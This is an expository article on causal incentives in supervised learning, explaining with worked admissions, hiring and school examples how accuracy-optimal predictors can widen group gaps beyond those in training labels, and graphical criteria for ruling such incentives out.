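# Causal Incentives in Supervised Learning: When Optimal Predictors Add or Amplify Effects Absent from the Training Labels

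## Predictors, causal graphs and the meaning of an incentive

In supervised learning, a program learns to predict an outcome from past cases whose outcomes are already recorded. Hospitals, courts, lenders and universities use the resulting predictors to help make decisions about people, and many researchers have studied whether the predictions treat groups, such as men and women, differently. They usually blame the data, because a model trained on records of biased decisions learns to repeat the bias. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) studies predictors whose predictions differ more between groups than the recorded outcomes do, sometimes when the recorded outcomes show no group difference at all.

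Training for accuracy can produce a predictor that adds a difference between groups beyond any in the recorded outcomes. Roughly, this is because real predictors work from partial information, and the best guess from partial information can err further in one group's favour than in another's. A perfectly accurate predictor would add no difference, because it would output the recorded outcome for every person, and its average prediction for each group would equal that group's average outcome. We need some vocabulary to say exactly when training adds a difference.

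The label, Y, is the outcome recorded in the training data, and the prediction, Ŷ, is the model's output for it. A feature is a variable that the predictor receives as input. The protected attribute, A, also called the sensitive attribute, is a characteristic such as sex or race whose influence on the predictions is in question. It may or may not be a feature. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Two common losses are squared error, (Y − Ŷ)², and zero-one loss, which is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right.

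### A small causal model

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, build a three-variable model of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, whose records Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975. In those records the admission rate for men was 14 percentage points higher than the rate for women. Let A be the applicant's sex (1 for male, 0 for female), D the department (1 for sciences, 0 for arts and humanities) and Y the decision (1 for admission). Each variable gets a function:

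- A = 1 if n₁ < 0.5, otherwise 0
- D = 1 if n₂ < 0.5 + 0.2A, otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if n₃ < 0.1 + 0.7D, otherwise 0

The n's are independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1, that stand for whatever the model leaves out. Here n₂ is the applicant's own inclination toward science, and n₃ is the impression left at an interview.

This is a complete structural causal model. The general definition, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has four parts: a set of observed variables, a set of unobserved noise variables, a function that computes each observed variable from its direct causes and its noise, and a probability distribution over the noise. Once the noise is drawn, the functions determine every observed variable. The model's graph has a node for each observed variable and an arrow into it from each of its direct causes, called its parents. No variable may depend on itself, directly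 or through other variables, so the graph has no cycles. The admissions model's graph is A → D → Y.

In this model, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to the sciences, which admit 80% of their applicants, while the rest apply to arts and humanities, which admit 10%. The university therefore admits 59% of men and 45% of women, which gives the 14-point gap in the records. Sex makes no difference to admission within a department, but the gap alone does not establish this. Plečko and Bareinboim's general version of the model has a direct term for sex in the admission function, and a model in which men and women choose departments at the same rates but admissions officers raise men's chance of admission by 14 percentage points yields the same gap.

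That more general model needs an extra arrow, A → Y. An arrow only allows a function to use an input, and the coefficient on that input may be zero, so the strong assumptions in a causal graph are its missing arrows. The three functions above are therefore compatible with both the larger graph and the smaller one.

### Conditioning and intervening

Conditioning on D = 1 means looking only at the people who applied to the sciences. They are 58% male because men apply there more often, so an applicant's department is evidence about their sex. Intervening to set D = 1, usually written do(D = 1), means replacing the function for D with the constant 1, as if the university sent every applicant to the sciences regardless of inclination. The group is then 50% male, like the population, since changing somebody's department does not change their sex. Everitt, Fox and colleagues make the general point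 in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that information can flow in both directions along an arrow, but influence flows only forward.

The two operations agree for A in this model because nothing in the model causes A, but they do not agree in general.

Structural models, unlike tables of probabilities, can also be used to answer questions about individuals. For example, an applicant with n₂ = 0.6 and n₃ = 0.5 would apply to the sciences and get in as a man, but as a woman with the same inclination and interview would apply to arts and humanities and be rejected. In the model, 14% of applicants are in this position, because sex determines the department for a fifth of applicants and the department determines admission for 70% of those. Ashurst and colleagues point out that their purely statistical results would also hold in a Bayesian network, a weaker kind of model that represents only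 dependencies. Their results about effects along particular causal paths require the functions in a structural model.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Much of the later theory depends on using a graph to determine whether one variable can carry information about another once certain variables are known. This is done with d-separation, a method of inspecting the paths between variables. A path is a sequence of distinct nodes, each joined to the next by an arrow pointing in either direction. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *Causal Bayesian Networks*, draw an admissions graph that includes the applicant's qualifications. In that graph, the path gender → department → admission is causal because every arrow points forward. The sequence gender → department → admission ← qualifications is also a path, but it isn't causal because the last arrow points backward.

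A chain is one of three ways to arrange a path around a middle node. In the chain A → D → Y from the Berkeley model, A gives information about Y only while D is unknown. For example, among science applicants, men and women have the same 80% chance of admission.

A second example, which Ashurst and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Chiappa and Isaac, illustrates the other two arrangements. Students on a music course have high or low aptitude, M. They take a first test, T, at the start of the course and a final test, Y, at the end. Half the men and half the women have high aptitude. The final test is unbiased between the sexes, but the first is not. Every man with high aptitude passes the first test, but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. Among students with low aptitude, 5% of each sex pass it. The graph is A → T ← M → Y, where A is the student's sex.

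The path T ← M → Y is a fork, where aptitude (M) affects both the first test result (T) and the final one (Y). Students who do well on the first test tend to do well on the final one, though neither result causes the other, and this association disappears among students of equal aptitude. As in a chain, information flows between the end nodes unless we condition on the middle node.

A collider works the opposite way. In A → T ← M, two arrows meet at T, and sex and aptitude are independent until we condition on the test result. The counts below are for 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

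| | Passed first test | Failed first test |
|---|---|---|
| Men, high aptitude | 500 | 0 |
| Men, low aptitude | 25 | 475 |
| Women, high aptitude | 450 | 50 |
| Women, low aptitude | 25 | 475 |
| Share of men with high aptitude | 95.2% | 0% |
| Share of women with high aptitude | 94.7% | 9.5% |

In the whole class, a student's sex doesn't help predict aptitude, since half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. Among students who failed the first test, it does help, because a man who failed certainly has low aptitude, while a woman who failed has nearly a one in ten chance of high aptitude, since the test's bias could also explain her result. Two independent causes become dependent once their common effect is known. Aptitude also drives the final test result Y, so sex helps predict Y among students with the same first result, even though men and women pass the final test at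 identical rates overall. A predictor that receives the first result T but not sex A therefore lacks information that would help it predict Y.

In general, a set of known variables Z blocks a path if some chain or fork node on the path is in Z, or if the path has a collider that is not in Z and has no descendant in Z. Descendants count because they carry information about the collider. For example, knowing that someone has a certificate for passing the first test has much the same effect as knowing the result. If Z blocks every path between two variables, then Z d-separates them, and they are independent given Z in every structural causal model with that graph. Otherwise they are d-connected. They may then be dependent, but need not be, because particular functions can cancel the dependence or ignore an arrow. If the probabilities are drawn at random, d-connected variables are almost always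 dependent.

### Prediction as a decision

Suppose the university now trains a model on its old admissions data to predict the decision from the department alone. We keep the causal graph of the data and add two nodes. The first is the prediction, Ŷ, whose parents are the features the model uses. Here its only parent is D, because the developer has withheld the applicant's sex, A. The second is a utility node, U, which takes Y and Ŷ as inputs and returns minus the loss, so that higher is better. Ashurst and colleagues call the result a supervised-learning graph.

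Unlike the other variables, Ŷ starts without a function. The functions for A, D and Y describe how the world works, and the developer chooses the function for U. Any function from departments to predictions could be used for Ŷ, and training searches among these functions. Choosing one gives an ordinary structural causal model again, in which one can condition and intervene as before. The developer knows which features the model receives and which loss it trains on, so the part of the graph around Ŷ is easier to be sure of than the rest. The features need not be causes of the label. A model that predicts a disease from its symptoms, for example, takes effects of Y as inputs.

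Decision and utility nodes come from influence diagrams, a tool of decision analysis. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates their first use to 1973, when analysts modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf wanted to value the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency collected there, but had too many scenarios for a conventional decision tree. People went on to use the diagrams to make better decisions, until Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used them instead to predict what a system will do after training on a given objective.

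That prediction rests on the idea of an optimal predictor, which is a rule from features to predictions with the lowest expected loss that any rule using only those features can achieve. No rule based on department alone can match the records perfectly, because admission also depends on the interview impression n₃.

Under zero-one loss, the optimal predictor for the Berkeley model predicts "admit" for every science applicant, because 80% of them are admitted, and "reject" for every arts and humanities applicant, because only 10% are. This rule is right about 84% of the time, and no other rule does as well. It predicts admission for 70% of men and 50% of women, a gap of 20 percentage points, compared with 14 in the records.

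An optimal predictor can widen a gap in its training labels by making uneven errors. This one overstates men's admission rate by 11 points and women's by 5. Nothing went wrong in training, and a less accurate predictor might well have had a smaller gap. Under squared error, the optimal predictor outputs 0.8 and 0.1 instead, and the gap stays at 14 points. Ashurst and colleagues measure the added difference with a quantity they call introduced total variation.

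### Three claims about incentives

A property is incentivised when every optimal predictor in a given causal model has it. The definition requires "every" because several predictors can tie for the lowest expected loss. If a department admitted applicants by a fair coin toss, a predictor with access to sex could answer "admit" for men and "reject" for women and still be optimal. A predictor that treated them alike would also be optimal. Nothing in the training setup favours the first predictor over the second, so the definition rightly doesn't count treating men and women differently as incentivised.

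It is easy to run this together with two weaker claims. The weakest is that a predictor could have the property. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, imagine a model that estimates a driver's risk of a car accident from marital status and home address. In their hypothetical, marital status is unrelated to accidents, while race influences where people live and address is associated with recorded accidents. A predictor could respond to marital status, since it receives it. But an optimal predictor can ignore it, and so there is no incentive to respond. Race is different even though the model never receives it, because an optimal predictor may have to use address, and then a change in race would change the prediction by way of address. (Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive.)

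"May have to" expresses the next claim up, that a graph is compatible with an incentive. A graph is compatible if at least one model with that graph, for some choice of functions and noise, has the property under all its optimal predictors. The model behind an actual dataset may not have this property. For example, if the sciences in the Berkeley model admit 30% of applicants rather than 80%, the graph stays the same, but the optimal prediction under zero-one loss becomes "reject" for everybody. The predictions then have no gap, although the labels have a gap of 4 points.

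Only the strongest claim, that this particular data distribution has the incentive, describes what training will reward in the case at hand, and establishing it requires the distribution's numerical values as well as the causal graph. Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that the graph alone can rule out an incentive but never confirm one. Ruling one out guarantees only that some optimal predictor lacks the property; others may still have it, as in the coin toss example.

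"Incentive" here describes a scoring rule and a data source, not an intention of the model. A tax code can similarly reward people for bricking up windows without anyone wanting darker houses. Zero-one loss depends only on the label and the prediction, not on sex, so the Berkeley predictor was not aiming at the 20-point gap. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, distinguishes influence that helps a system gain utility from influence that is only a side effect. By that distinction, the added gap looks like a side effect of predicting accurately.

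An incentive is also a property of optimal predictors, and trained models are not always close to optimal. They fall short when the model class is too simple for the task or there is too little training data. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list computing limits and the choice of learning algorithm among the other factors that shape behaviour. A model trained on only a dozen past applications might miss the pattern in the Berkeley records, or learn a more extreme pattern than the records contain.

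## Measuring how much group difference a predictor adds

To tell whether training rewards a predictor for widening a gap, one needs a measure of the gap that applies to labels and predictions alike. Ashurst and colleagues use a difference between averages. The average total variation (ATV) of a numerical variable V is

ATV(V) = E(V | A = a₁) − E(V | A = a₀)

where E(V | A = a) is the mean of V among people whose protected attribute has the value a. The value a₀ stands for a baseline group, such as men, and a₁ for a marginalised group, such as women. If the attribute has more than two values, as race usually does, each comparison picks out two of them. The mean of a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 and 0 is simply a rate, so the ATV of the Berkeley admissions decisions is 0.45 − 0.59 = −0.14. Plečko and Bareinboim note that the same quantity also goes by the name "parity gap".

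The introduced total variation (ITV) is the size of the gap in the predictions minus the size of the gap in the labels:

ITV = |ATV(Ŷ)| − |ATV(Y)|

ITV is positive when the predictor widens the gap, zero when it reproduces the gap, and negative when it narrows the gap. The Berkeley predictor trained under zero-one loss has an ITV of 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06. In the variant where the optimal predictor rejects everybody, ITV is −0.04. Both ATVs are differences between conditional averages, so anyone with a table of groups, labels and predictions can estimate ITV without knowing the causal graph.

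ITV uses absolute values so that it compares the sizes of the group differences. Without them, the sign of the result would depend on which group the analyst chose as the baseline. With men as the baseline, a predictor that changed women's disadvantage from −0.14 to −0.20 would score −0.06, even though the gap grew.

However, ITV does not show when a group difference changes direction. Suppose a model predicts from applicants' degrees whether they will pass a test. All the men hold a degree whose holders pass 40% of the time. A fifth of the women hold a degree whose holders always pass, and the rest hold one whose holders always fail. So 40% of men pass, compared with 20% of women. Under zero-one loss, the optimal predictor outputs "fail" for every man, since each is more likely to fail than to pass, and "pass" for only the women who pass. ITV is zero because the gap is still 20 points, even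 though it now favours women instead of men. It is safer to report the two signed ATVs alongside ITV.

### The hiring test

Ashurst and colleagues illustrate ITV with a model that predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test. The label Y is 1 for a pass, and the only feature is the applicant's degree, D, which is either maths or statistics. The graph of the data is the chain A → D → Y, as in the Berkeley model. Among men, 80% have maths degrees and 20% have statistics degrees, while among women the shares are reversed. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%. The pass rates are therefore

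- men: 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.506
- women: 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.494

The labels have a gap of 0.012, or little more than one percentage point. What happens to this gap depends on the loss.

| | Maths | Statistics | Mean for men | Mean for women | Gap | ITV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 | |
| Optimal predictions, squared error | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.506 | 0.494 | 0.012 | 0 |
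| Optimal predictions, zero-one loss | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.588 |

As in the Berkeley model, the optimal prediction for each degree is its pass rate under squared error and its more common result under zero-one loss. Averaging the pass rates over a group's mix of degrees gives the group's own pass rate. Under zero-one loss, the two degrees receive opposite predictions even though their pass rates differ by two percentage points, so the gap between the average predictions for men and women equals the full difference in the shares of each who study maths.

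The zero-one predictor gains very little accuracy this way. If men and women apply in equal numbers, a rule that outputs "pass" for everybody is right 50% of the time and has no gap. The zero-one predictor is right 51% of the time, which is one more correct prediction per hundred applicants, but its gap is fifty times the size of the one in the labels.

*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a more extreme case, in which a company has hired 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones, and trains a model that receives gender as an input. The optimal predictor under zero-one loss hires every man and no woman, so the gap grows from 2 points to 100. Plecko and Bareinboim call this bias amplification, and use a quantity called the margin complement to trace the extra 98 points to the rounding of each person's score. Researchers who study trained classifiers have their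 own metrics for bias amplification.

### Separation and sufficiency

Two older criteria, both conditional independence statements, also compare predictions with labels across groups. Separation holds when Ŷ is independent of A given Y. In the hiring test, separation would mean that men and women who pass receive each prediction at the same rate, and so do men and women who fail. When labels and predictions are both yes-or-no, separation means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) introduced the criterion as "equalised odds".

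Sufficiency holds when Y is independent of A given Ŷ, which means that gender adds no information about an applicant's result once the prediction is known. Sufficiency is close to calibration by group, which requires that among applicants with a score of 0.7, 70% of the men and 70% of the women pass, and likewise for every other score. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, explain that any score calibrated by group satisfies sufficiency, and that relabeling the values of a score that satisfies sufficiency can make it calibrated by group.

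The two criteria conflicted in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, recount that the news organisation ProPublica accused the tool of racial bias because its risk ratings violated a version of separation. The company behind the tool replied that its scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants, which is a version of sufficiency, and both claims were correct. The criteria conflict because, as Benger and Ligett explain in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, no predictor can satisfy both if labels depend on group and every combination of group, label and prediction can occur.

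Ashurst and colleagues prove that separation rules out positive ITV when the label is 0 or 1 and the prediction lies between 0 and 1. Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of positive labels in groups a₁ and a₀. Let r be the mean prediction among people with Y = 1, and s the mean prediction among people with Y = 0. Separation makes r and s the same in both groups. In a group with label rate p, the mean prediction is therefore pr + (1 − p)s, which equals s + p(r − s). Subtracting one group's mean from the other's gives

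ATV(Ŷ) = (p₁ − p₀)(r − s) = ATV(Y) × (r − s)

Since r and s both lie between 0 and 1, r − s lies between −1 and 1, so the gap in the predictions cannot exceed the gap in the labels. The factor r − s reflects how well the predictor distinguishes positive cases from negative ones. For example, suppose that in both groups a predictor outputs "pass" for 90% of the people who pass and 20% of the people who fail. A 10-point gap in the labels then becomes a 7-point gap in the predictions.

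The proof works only if the label is binary. Suppose the label is a test mark of 0, 0.5 or 1. Every man gets 0.5, while half the women get 0 and half get 1, so both groups average 0.5. A predictor that outputs 1 for any mark of 0.5 or more, and 0 otherwise, satisfies separation because its output depends only on the mark. But its average output is 1 for men and 0.5 for women, so the ITV is 0.5.

Swapping Y and Ŷ in the proof yields a mirror result. If the prediction is 0 or 1 and the label lies between 0 and 1, sufficiency rules out negative ITV. Let u be the mean label among people with Ŷ = 1, and v the mean label among people with Ŷ = 0. Sufficiency makes these the same in both groups, so

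ATV(Y) = ATV(Ŷ) × (u − v)

and the gap in the labels cannot exceed the gap in the predictions.

The zero-one hiring predictor satisfies sufficiency exactly, but its ITV is still 0.588. It outputs "pass" for maths graduates, 51% of whom pass, and "fail" for statistics graduates, 49% of whom pass, and these rates are the same for men and women. In the formula, u − v is only 0.02, so a label gap of 0.012 requires a prediction gap of 0.6. Among yes-or-no predictors that satisfy sufficiency, the least informative about the label amplify a given label gap the most.

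The same predictor is far from satisfying separation. Among applicants who pass, it outputs "pass" for 81% of the men and 21% of the women. Among those who fail, it outputs "pass" for 79% of the men and 19% of the women.

The squared-error predictor sorts applicants into the same two classes but outputs 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 1 and 0. It also satisfies sufficiency and fails separation, but its ITV is zero, so failing separation does not imply that the gap has grown. The result for sufficiency needs binary predictions because changing the output values can change the gap without affecting sufficiency. For example, a predictor with outputs of 0.501 and 0.499 would still satisfy sufficiency, but it would shrink the gap to 0.0012.

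Benger and Ligett point out that rounding a score at a single threshold generally breaks sufficiency, even when the score is perfectly calibrated within each group. The hiring test still satisfies sufficiency after rounding because its score takes only two values, one on each side of the threshold. Suppose instead that half of the men above the threshold had physics degrees, with a 90% pass rate, while all the women above it had maths degrees. A prediction of "pass" would then be right for 70.5% of men and 51% of women.

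To restore sufficiency, Benger and Ligett construct an algorithm that takes a calibrated score and group membership, randomises some decisions, and returns the best yes-or-no classifier that meets the criterion. By the result above, this classifier cannot have a smaller gap than the labels, so sufficiency is the wrong constraint for someone who wants to shrink the gap.

Ordinary training tends towards sufficiency without any constraint. In the experiments of *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018), learned scores came closer to sufficiency as the training set grew, and for race the violation approached zero. The violation of separation did not shrink. The explanation requires a flexible enough model, enough data, and features that roughly predict the group. These findings concern scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. A score calibrated by group has an ITV of zero,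 because its mean in each group equals that group's label rate. Rounding the score to a yes-or-no decision can then add a gap, as in the hiring test.

### Introduced mutual information

ATV compares the averages of two groups, so it does not apply to labels without a numerical order, such as a choice of occupation. For these, Ashurst and colleagues use mutual information. The mutual information I(X; A) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about A. It is zero exactly when X and A are independent. The conditional version, I(X; A | Z), is the average reduction in uncertainty about A from learning X when Z is already known.

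The building blocks come from Hertweck and Räz:

- The independence gap, I(Ŷ; A), is the dependence between predictions and group.
- The legacy, I(Y; A), is the dependence already present in the labels.
- The separation gap, I(Ŷ; A | Y), is zero exactly when separation holds.
- The sufficiency gap, I(Y; A | Ŷ), is zero exactly when sufficiency holds.

Introduced mutual information is the independence gap minus the legacy. To relate it to the two criteria, consider how much the label and the prediction together reveal about the group. One can count this by learning the label first or by learning the prediction first, and the total is the same:

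I(Y; A) + I(Ŷ; A | Y) = I(Ŷ; A) + I(Y; A | Ŷ)

Rearranging gives

I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; A) = I(Ŷ; A | Y) − I(Y; A | Ŷ)

so introduced mutual information equals the separation gap minus the sufficiency gap. Neither gap can be negative. The separation gap is therefore an upper limit on the information a predictor introduces, and the sufficiency gap is a limit on how much it can remove. Unlike the two results about ITV, these bounds hold for any number of groups and label values, and they still say something when a criterion is only approximately satisfied.

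In the hiring test with equal numbers of men and women, an applicant's gender has 1 bit of uncertainty. The zero-one prediction gives the same information as the degree. Knowing either leaves 0.722 bits, so the independence gap is 0.278 bits. Knowing the test result leaves almost the whole bit, so the legacy is about 0.0001 bits. Introduced mutual information is therefore 0.278 bits to three decimal places. The sufficiency gap is zero, as shown above, so the separation gap is also 0.278 bits.

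The squared-error predictor has the same introduced mutual information, 0.278 bits, but its ITV is zero. Mutual information depends on which applicants get different outputs, not on the values of those outputs, so outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 count the same as outputs of 1 and 0. The predictions reveal far more about gender than the test results do, but the average man's score is barely higher than the average woman's. If the predictions are used to decide who gets a job or how much somebody pays, ITV is closer to what people would complain about.

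The identity also implies that the independence gap and the sufficiency gap add up to at least the legacy, so no predictor can keep both gaps small when labels depend strongly on group. Because the data fix the legacy, the separation gap rises and falls with the independence gap unless the sufficiency gap changes to offset it. Hertweck and Räz found this pattern when they trained predictors on three standard datasets with a penalty on one gap at a time. Penalising either the independence gap or the separation gap improved both independence and separation, but penalising the sufficiency gap did not improve separation.

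### What ITV leaves out

A predictor can treat individuals very badly without affecting either group's average. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, describe a hiring model that approves qualified candidates from a privileged group and unqualified candidates from an unprivileged one, and rejects everybody else. If half of each group is qualified, the model approves half of each group. ITV is therefore zero, even though the model rejects every qualified member of the unprivileged group. Introduced mutual information is also zero, even though the separation gap and the sufficiency gap are each one bit, the largest value possible with two equal groups. Hamman and Dutta show that the two gaps share a component, the information about group that the label and prediction carry jointly but not separately. Introduced mutual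 information is the difference between the two gaps, so this shared component cancels out.

ITV also does not show which causal paths contribute to a gap. The Berkeley gap has the same ATV whether department choice or biased admissions officers account for it. A predictor could shift a gap from one path to another without changing its total size, and ITV would still be zero. Splitting a gap by path requires a causal model. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) does this for the gender gap in the Adult dataset, a standard collection of income records. Given the causal graph it assumes, the paper attributes about 16 of the gap's roughly 19 percentage points to a direct effect of gender.

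ITV also doesn't depend on whether the label gap was fair. A model that perfectly reproduces the decisions of officers who favour men has an ITV of zero. Shrinking the gap, which gives a negative ITV, can also be harmful. If the labels record illness and one group really is sicker, the predictor may understate how much care that group needs.

ITV is a statistical quantity, and interpreting it causally requires an extra assumption. Plečko and Bareinboim split total variation into a causal and a non-causal part. The causal part is the total effect, which is the change in the mean outcome if an intervention set everyone's attribute to a₁ rather than a₀. The non-causal part comes from the difference between intervening on the attribute and conditioning on it, and is zero when A is unconfounded, meaning that nothing influences both A and the outcome through separate routes. ITV equals the size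 of A's total effect on the predictions minus the size of its total effect on the labels if A is unconfounded with respect to both.

That assumption holds in the Berkeley and hiring models, where nothing causes gender, but it is less likely to hold for attributes that people acquire. *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026) compares pupils with and without an ADHD diagnosis. If diagnosis rates vary with family background, and background separately affects results in science and maths, the two groups will differ even if they are treated identically.

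ITV can be positive even when changing a pupil's diagnosis would change neither their result nor the prediction. Suppose half of all pupils come from poorer families. Of the poorer pupils, 20% have a diagnosis and 49% pass maths, compared with 10% and 51% of the richer pupils. Diagnosis has no effect on the result. A zero-one predictor that receives only family income outputs "pass" for richer pupils and "fail" for poorer ones. Richer pupils make up 33% of those with a diagnosis and 53% of those without, so the predicted pass rates of these two groups differ by about 0.196. Their actual pass rates differ by about 0.004, so ITV is about 0.19.

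## Which causal graphs allow an incentive to add group difference

A causal graph without numbers can sometimes show that a predictor would have no incentive to add to the group gap in the labels, whatever the numbers are. It cannot show how large the predictor's gap will be. Ashurst and colleagues point out that this is useful before anybody has built the system, or when its owner keeps the outputs private. An auditor may know, for example, that ability affects both test scores and job performance, without being able to measure ability. To check the graph, the auditor finds the features that an optimal predictor could need, and then sees whether any of them is statistically connected to the protected attribute.

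### Requisite features

Let F be the set of features, which are the parents of Ŷ. A feature W is requisite if it is d-connected to the utility node U given Ŷ and every other feature in F, and nonrequisite otherwise.

The definition conditions on Ŷ because otherwise every feature would be connected to U through the path W → Ŷ → U. Conditioning on Ŷ blocks that path, so only paths through the label Y can be open. W therefore meets the definition exactly when it is d-connected to Y given the other features.

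Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a hypothetical university that predicts new students' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school a student attends, the high school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the university grade. Gender affects nothing except the prediction. The graph consists of these paths:

- race → high school → education → grade → U
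- high school → predicted grade → U
- gender → predicted grade

Gender is nonrequisite because, when the high school and the predicted grade are known, the only two paths from gender to U are blocked. The path gender → predicted grade → U is a chain, blocked at the predicted grade because that node is known. The path gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → U is open at the predicted grade, which is a known collider, but blocked at the high school, which is a known fork.

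High school is requisite because it has an open path to U when gender and the predicted grade are known. The path high school → education → grade → U is open because it has no collider and no known node between its ends.

Whether there is an incentive to add group difference depends on which features the model receives, as well as on causal relationships in the world. If the university could measure the quality of each student's education and included it as a feature, education would block the path from high school to grade, and high school would become nonrequisite.

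The test matters because every supervised-learning model has an optimal predictor that uses only requisite features. This lemma does not follow immediately from the definition of a requisite feature, because the definition checks each feature assuming all the others are still available, while the lemma discards all the nonrequisite ones at once.

Everitt and colleagues justify this with a property of d-separation called intersection. Suppose an open path led from U to some nonrequisite feature when only Ŷ and the requisite features were known. Let X be the first nonrequisite feature on that path. Learning the values of the other nonrequisite features could not block the path from U to X, because none of them lies on it. X would then be d-connected to U given all the other features, which would make it requisite, a contradiction. So no such path exists, and the nonrequisite features together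 add no information about U beyond what Ŷ and the requisite features provide. The expected loss of each possible output then depends only on the requisite features, so a rule that picks the best output for each combination of their values is optimal.

Statistical independence does not always have this property. Suppose the hiring model from the previous section received each applicant's degree twice, in two identical columns. Given either column, the other is independent of the test result, so testing one column at a time would mark both as useless, and discarding both would leave the model with nothing to predict from. In the graph, separate arrows run from the degree to each column, and both columns are requisite.

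The test is older than its use for fairness. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), Fagiuoli and Zaffalon used d-separation to detect nonrequisite observations in 1998, and Ross Shachter showed around the same time that his Bayes-ball algorithm could also find them. One purpose was to reduce the computation needed to solve decision problems. In *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs*, Nilsson and Lauritzen (2013) explain that deleting the arrows from nonrequisite inputs leaves the maximum expected utility unchanged. In their example, deleting these arrows reduced the largest set of variables that had to be processed together from six variables to four.

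A requisite feature need not be useful in a given model, because the graph alone determines whether a feature is requisite. Shachter (2016), in *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams*, calls an observation "material" if it changes the choice and thereby improves it. Whether a feature is material depends on the model's numerical values.

### The criterion for arbitrary losses

In their main theorem on ITV, Ashurst and colleagues prove that a supervised-learning graph is compatible with a model in which every optimal predictor has positive ITV if and only if some requisite feature is d-connected to A. The theorem uses d-connection without conditioning on any variable, so a collider blocks any path it lies on.

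In the grade example, the graph meets the criterion when race is the protected attribute, because race has an arrow into high school, which is a requisite feature. If gender is the protected attribute instead, the only feature connected to it is gender itself, which is nonrequisite because the path gender → predicted grade ← high school is blocked at the collider. So no model with this graph creates an incentive to add a gender gap, regardless of what the schools are like or which loss the university uses for training.

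The connection to A doesn't have to be causal. In the previous section's ADHD example, family income is requisite and connected to the diagnosis, so the graph meets the criterion even though changing a pupil's diagnosis would not change the prediction. The graphical condition for a response incentive is stricter because it requires a directed path from A to a requisite feature.

The "only if" half of the theorem has a short proof. Suppose that no requisite feature is d-connected to A. Let R be the set of requisite features, and use the lemma to choose an optimal predictor that depends only on R. For any group a:

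1. E(Ŷ | a) = E( E(Ŷ | F, a) | a ). The mean prediction in a group is the average, over the group's members, of the mean prediction for people with their features.
2. = E( E(Ŷ | F) | a ). The predictor computes Ŷ from the features alone, so group membership adds nothing once the features are known.
3. = E( E(Ŷ | R) | a ). This predictor ignores the nonrequisite features.
4. = E( E(Ŷ | R) ). By assumption A is d-separated from R, so the requisite features have the same distribution in every group.
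5. = E(Ŷ). Averaging over everybody gives the overall mean.

The mean prediction is therefore the same in every group, so ATV(Ŷ) = 0 and ITV = −|ATV(Y)|, which cannot be positive. An incentive requires every optimal predictor to have positive ITV, so one optimal predictor of this kind rules it out.

The proof shows the stronger result that some optimal predictor has no group gap at all, even if the labels depend strongly on A. For arbitrary losses, a graph can therefore rule out an incentive to add to a gap only if it also rules out an incentive to have one. If a useful feature carries any information about group membership, the graph alone is not enough to distinguish a predictor that reproduces the labels' gap from one that multiplies it.

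Ashurst and colleagues note that the two conditions can be restated as conditional independencies, so this half of the theorem can be adapted to cases where the joint distribution is known but the graph is not. In the example with the duplicated degree column, neither copy appears requisite when checked alone, yet every optimal predictor under zero-one loss has the same large ITV as before the duplication. Anyone using the distribution should therefore discard non-requisite features one at a time and repeat the test after each removal. They should also check that A is independent of the remaining features taken together, since two features can each be independent of A but reveal it in combination.

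### Why the "if" half needs its own proof

By the completeness theorem for d-separation, any two d-connected variables are dependent in some model with the same graph. But this does not by itself show that if A is connected to W, and W to the label, some model makes the predictions depend on A.

The proof of that theorem relies on being able to choose the function at every node freely, but here optimality fixes the function at Ŷ once the rest of the model is specified. A feature and the label can be strongly dependent even when the feature makes no difference to the optimal prediction. For example, if 80% of maths graduates and 60% of statistics graduates passed the hiring test, the optimal prediction under zero-one loss would be "pass" for all of them.

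Everitt and colleagues faced the same problem when they proved that the requisite-feature test is complete for the value of information. They argue that Nielsen and Jensen's 1999 attempt failed at this step because it showed that utility could depend on an observation, but not that seeing the observation would raise the achievable utility. Their own proof builds a model in which every optimal policy has to use the observation. Ashurst and colleagues adapt this construction and also require the two groups' average predictions to differ by more than their average labels.

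### A collider model with fair labels

The simplest case with a collider has the graph A → W ← S → Y, where W is the only feature. This is the graph of the music course from the first section, with W in place of the first test and S in place of aptitude. The functions are:

- S = 1 with probability 0.6, otherwise −1
- Y = S
- A = 1 with probability 0.9, otherwise 0
- W = A × S
- U = Ŷ × Y

The prediction can be −1, 0 or 1. The utility is highest when Ŷ has the same sign as Y, and zero-one loss would lead to the same optimal rule.

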